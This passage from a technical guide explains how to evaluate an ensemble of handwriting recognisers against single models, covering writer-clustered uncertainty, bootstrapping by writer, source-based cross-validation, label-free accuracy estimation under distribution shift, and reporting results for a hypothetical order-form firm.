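Measuring the variation between training runs requires repeating the experiment with new seeds. Abe and colleagues used only five copies, leaving out one at a time to form five ensembles of four. Any two of these ensembles share three members, so their scores probably vary less than those of separately trained ensembles. Twenty copies would give five ensembles of four with no members in common.

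### A single model of equal cost

The ensemble should be compared with its average member, the member that scored best on validation data, and a single model that needs the same amount of computation. For convolutional networks, a model twice as wide as each member is a close match for an ensemble of four, because doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its parameters and computation. In Zhang and Bottou's experiments, the double-width ResNet-50 had 94 million parameters, the same as four ordinary ResNet-50s.

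The developer should state which resource the ensemble and the larger network use in equal amounts, because the choice can change the result, as it did for Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' language models. The developer should also tune the larger network as much as the ensemble's members, since a poorly trained network would make the ensemble look better than it is.

### Why 5,000 characters can count as 850

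Suppose the firm's test set has 100 new writers with 50 characters each. As with AHCD's 12 test writers, errors that cluster by writer make the result less certain than the number of images suggests. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Leslie Kish's 1965 approximation:

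$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho\,(B-1)$$

Here $B$ is the number of characters per writer, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between writers. With $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is $1+0.1\times 49=5.9$, so the 5,000 characters are equivalent to $5{,}000/5.9$, or about 850, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect, about 2.4, so the 95% confidence interval for a recogniser with 95% accuracy widens from ±0.6 points to ±1.5.

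A correlation of 0.1 is large for a recogniser this accurate, because it implies that individual writers' accuracies have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The firm should estimate the correlation from its own results. The table shows why it should also sample more writers rather than collect more characters from each.

| Writers | Characters each | Images | Design effect | Equivalent independent images |
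|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5.9 | 850 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 20.9 | 960 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.9 | 2,630 |

At this correlation, 100 writers can never be worth more than 1,000 independent images, however much each of them writes.

Ignoring the clusters can make a result look far more certain than it is. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) simulated a three-class problem in which all observations from the same cluster had a correlation of 0.5. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 60.4% of the time, while intervals that allowed for the clusters contained it 92.5% of the time. When the correlation instead faded between observations further apart in the cluster, the ordinary intervals contained the true score 94.6% of the time. Handwriting is probably closer to the first case, since a person's style persists across all the characters they write.

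*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that needs no separate estimate of the correlation. For a large test set, it comes to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{w}D_w^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, and $D_w$ is writer $w$'s total score minus the expected total for that many images at the average rate. If the recogniser averages 95% and reads 45 of one writer's 50 characters, $D_w$ is 45 − 47.5, or −2.5. The standard error grows if writers differ consistently, because the deviations on one writer's images add up instead of cancelling.

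To judge a gain, the developer should put differences into this formula instead of accuracies. An image scores +1 if only the ensemble reads it correctly, −1 if only the single model does, and 0 otherwise. Poor handwriting often costs both models accuracy, so differences may be less clustered than accuracies. Suppose that on the 5,000 characters the ensemble corrects 100 errors and makes 50 new ones, a gain of 1 point. The interval for the gain depends heavily on how much the differences cluster by writer:

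| Correlation of differences within a writer | Design effect | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

McNemar's test assumes the first row, and would report a p-value below 0.001 in all three cases.

### Resampling by writer

Resampling, or bootstrapping, gives an interval without a formula. For a gain on new writers, it has four steps:

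1. Record, for every test image, whether the ensemble and the single model are right.
2. Draw 100 writers at random from the 100 in the test set, putting each back before drawing the next. Some writers then appear several times, and about 37 do not appear at all.
3. Calculate the gain on all the images by the writers in the draw, counting repeated writers repeatedly.
4. Repeat the draw at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

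An invented test set with six writers shows why resampling should draw whole writers rather than single images. Each writer contributes 100 images, and the ensemble's corrections minus its new errors are 12, 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1. The gain is 12 images in 600, or 2 points, and it all comes from the first writer because the other five sum to zero. If six writers are drawn with replacement, about a third of the draws leave out the first writer, and the gain in those draws is about zero. A draw of single images would almost never leave out all of that writer's images, so the gain would look steadier than it is.

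With very few writers, the interval is unreliable. For AHCD, which has 12 test writers, a simpler check is to count the writers on whom the ensemble did better. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 3.9% of the time.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) resampled clusters in this way on MMLU-Pro, a language-model test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. It drew whole subjects 1,000 times to see how much its correction for clustering could vary. In almost every draw, the test had too few questions to separate five or six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten.

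### Training on the same, other or all sources

A low score on a new scanner has two possible explanations. The images may be hard for any model, or the training data may lack something that the new scanner's images contain. Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *SOAK*, propose a form of cross-validation that can separate them. The researcher splits the data by source, such as scanner, and splits each source into $K$ parts, called folds. For each fold of each source, the researcher trains the model three times and tests it on that fold:

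- "Same" training uses the other folds of the same source.
- "Other" training uses the other folds of the other sources.
- "All" training uses the other folds of every source.

If "other" training does as well as "same" training, the firm can use its existing scans to build a recogniser for the new scanner. If it does much worse, the new images are readable but the existing scans are poor training data for them. If "all" beats "same", pooling the data helps. Hocking and colleagues test the differences with paired t-tests over the folds, though the p-values are approximate because the folds share training data. "Other" training can also do better just because the other sources are larger.

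They ran the method with a linear classifier on 20 datasets, and one comparison paired MNIST with the digits in EMNIST. With both sets upright, training on one and testing on the other raised the error by 36.7 to 38.8 points compared with "same" training. EMNIST's files store the digits on their side, and without rotating them upright the rise was 73.2 to 74.7 points. That is almost as large as the rise of 77.5 to 84.7 points from training on digits and testing on photographs of clothing, or the reverse.

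New writers cannot explain most of the 37-point rise, because both sets draw on the same two groups of NIST writers. Hocking and colleagues point to EMNIST's image preparation, which scales each digit to fill the available space. A linear classifier gives every pixel a fixed weight, so it is very sensitive to a digit's size and position. A convolutional network would probably lose less accuracy. Even so, a difference in preparation between two collections can look like a failure to generalise.

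The method also checks whether an existing split is fair. By this measure, the official training and test sets were similar for MNIST and EMNIST but not for KMNIST, a set of characters from classical Japanese texts. A low score on the KMNIST test set therefore partly reflects distribution shift.

A developer could calculate a soft-voting ensemble's gain under "same" and "other" training and compare the two, though Hocking and colleagues did not apply the method to soft voting. Their software can keep all of a writer's forms in the same fold, and it should be used that way because the "same" model would otherwise train on the test writers. With three scanners and five folds, the method takes 45 training runs for one model and 225 for an ensemble of five.

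### Estimating accuracy without labels

The firm may have thousands of phone photographs and nobody to label them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that it can sometimes estimate accuracy on such images from how often pairs of networks give the same answer. On shifts where accuracy before and after follows a straight line on the probit scale, agreement between pairs of networks follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the method takes four steps:

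1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled in-distribution images.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on those images and on the unlabelled shifted ones.
3. Fit a line to the pairs' agreement before and after the shift, on the probit scale.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each network's in-distribution accuracy into an estimate of its shifted accuracy.

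For example, suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of ordinary images agree on 80.3% of shifted ones, and pairs that agree on 96% of ordinary images agree on 89.9% of shifted ones. On a probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3. A network with 95% in-distribution accuracy should then score about 88.1% after the shift.

A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others after the shift. For two networks $h$ and $h'$, it assumes that

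$$\frac{z_{\text{shifted}}(h)+z_{\text{shifted}}(h')}{2}=g_{\text{shifted}}+a\left(\frac{z_{\text{in}}(h)+z_{\text{in}}(h')}{2}-g_{\text{in}}\right)$$

where $z$ is accuracy and $g$ is the pair's agreement, both on the probit scale, and $a$ is the slope of the agreement line. Only the two shifted accuracies on the left are unknown. Two networks give one equation with two unknowns, but three networks give three equations with three unknowns, so the method needs at least three. The table gives the refined version's average error.

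| Shift | $R^2$ of the agreement line | Average error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10.1, newly collected photographs | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR10.2, newly collected photographs | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 |
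| Camelyon17, tissue from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 |

The developer can see without labels that the last two estimates are doubtful, because the agreement points do not form a line. CIFAR10.2 is more troublesome because its agreement line fits almost perfectly but has a slope of 0.84, while the accuracy line has a slope of 0.77, and no one could detect this mismatch without labels. The method is also limited to neural networks, since the two lines did not match for random forests and other kinds of model.

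These errors are as large as most ensemble gains, so the firm can use the method to detect a large drop but not to confirm a gain of 1 or 2 points. The members of a deep ensemble are also poorly suited to fitting the line, because they have nearly equal accuracy and their pairs bunch together on the plot. Networks saved at different points of one training run spread out more. Using such networks, Baek, Jiang and colleagues got an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

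*ODP-Bench* compared ten ways of estimating accuracy under shift without labels, including the agreement method, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, and counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.7.

| Shifted data | What changes | Effective methods, of ten | Rank correlation, agreement method |
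|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | Artificial damage | 9 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | New collection | 5 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-R | Style | 4 | 0.93 |
| Satellite images | Time and region | 4 | 0.86 |
| WILDS wildlife photographs | Camera | 0 | 0.51 |
| Terra Incognita wildlife photographs | Camera | 0 | 0.42 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 1 | 0.47 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Patient group | 1 | −0.53 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 2 | −0.64 |

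The agreement method did well on several natural shifts and on artificial damage. It failed on both sets of wildlife cameras, and on Camelyon17 the networks it ranked highest tended to be the worst. On each of the three datasets where a shortcut stops working, at most one of the ten methods was effective. None was effective on CelebA, a set of face photographs from which networks learn that blond hair goes with women, and then confidently classify blond men as not blond. When the researchers split a dataset by class, without a strong shortcut, the methods worked about as well as usual, which suggests that the shortcuts caused the failure. A developer therefore can't rely on these estimates for a new camera or hospital, where a warning would be most useful.

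Testing on a small labelled sample is safer. Suppose exactly one of the ensemble and the single model is right on 5% of the images, and the ensemble is 2 points more accurate. Then about 500 independent images are enough to put the gain two standard errors above zero. Characters from the same writer are not independent, so the firm needs more images if it has several per writer. It should label a few characters from each of many people.

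### What to report

The results below are invented for the order-form example. The best member is the one with the highest score on validation data, and the larger network uses as much compute as the ensemble. The last column compares the ensemble with a trend the firm fitted to its single models for each shift.

| Test data | Average member | Best member | Larger network | Ensemble | Gain over average (points) | Share of errors removed | Effective robustness (points) |
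|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 95.0% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 1.0 | 20% | |
| New writers | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 1.2 | 17% | −0.1 |
| New writers, left-handed only | 85.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% | 84.5% | −0.5 | none | −2.6 |
| Phones | 88.1% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 90.1% | 2.0 | 17% | 0.2 |
| Heavy blur | 74.3% | 74.0% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 3.3 | 13% | 1.0 |

The ensemble's gain over its average member is larger for new writers and phones and under heavy blur than in-distribution. But the larger network does nearly as well on new writers and phones, so the ensemble has a clear lead only under heavy blur. The ensemble lowers accuracy for left-handed customers. This loss doesn't show in the row for all new writers, because few of them are left-handed, and averaging the gains over all the shifts would hide it too. Each gain should be reported with an interval from resampling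 writers and a range over random seeds.

To fill in the effective robustness column, the firm needs single models of widely different accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that varying a model's size, training length and amount of data usually moves it along the trend line, so the firm can produce such models with little compute by training small networks and stopping some of them early. It should then compare the ensemble's distance from the line with the single models' distances. If single models commonly lie a point above the line, the ensemble's extra point under heavy blur is not evidence of robustness. If the firm has only a handful of single models, it is better to leave the column empty.

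The firm should choose its groups, such as left-handed customers or users of one phone, before it sees the results, because a search like OODSelect's can find subsets on which almost any model looks bad. Even with fixed groups, the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance, especially when the groups are small. If the firm has 20 groups with 30 writers each, the worst one will usually look worse than it is, so the firm should collect data from more writers in that group before deciding that the ensemble fails on it.
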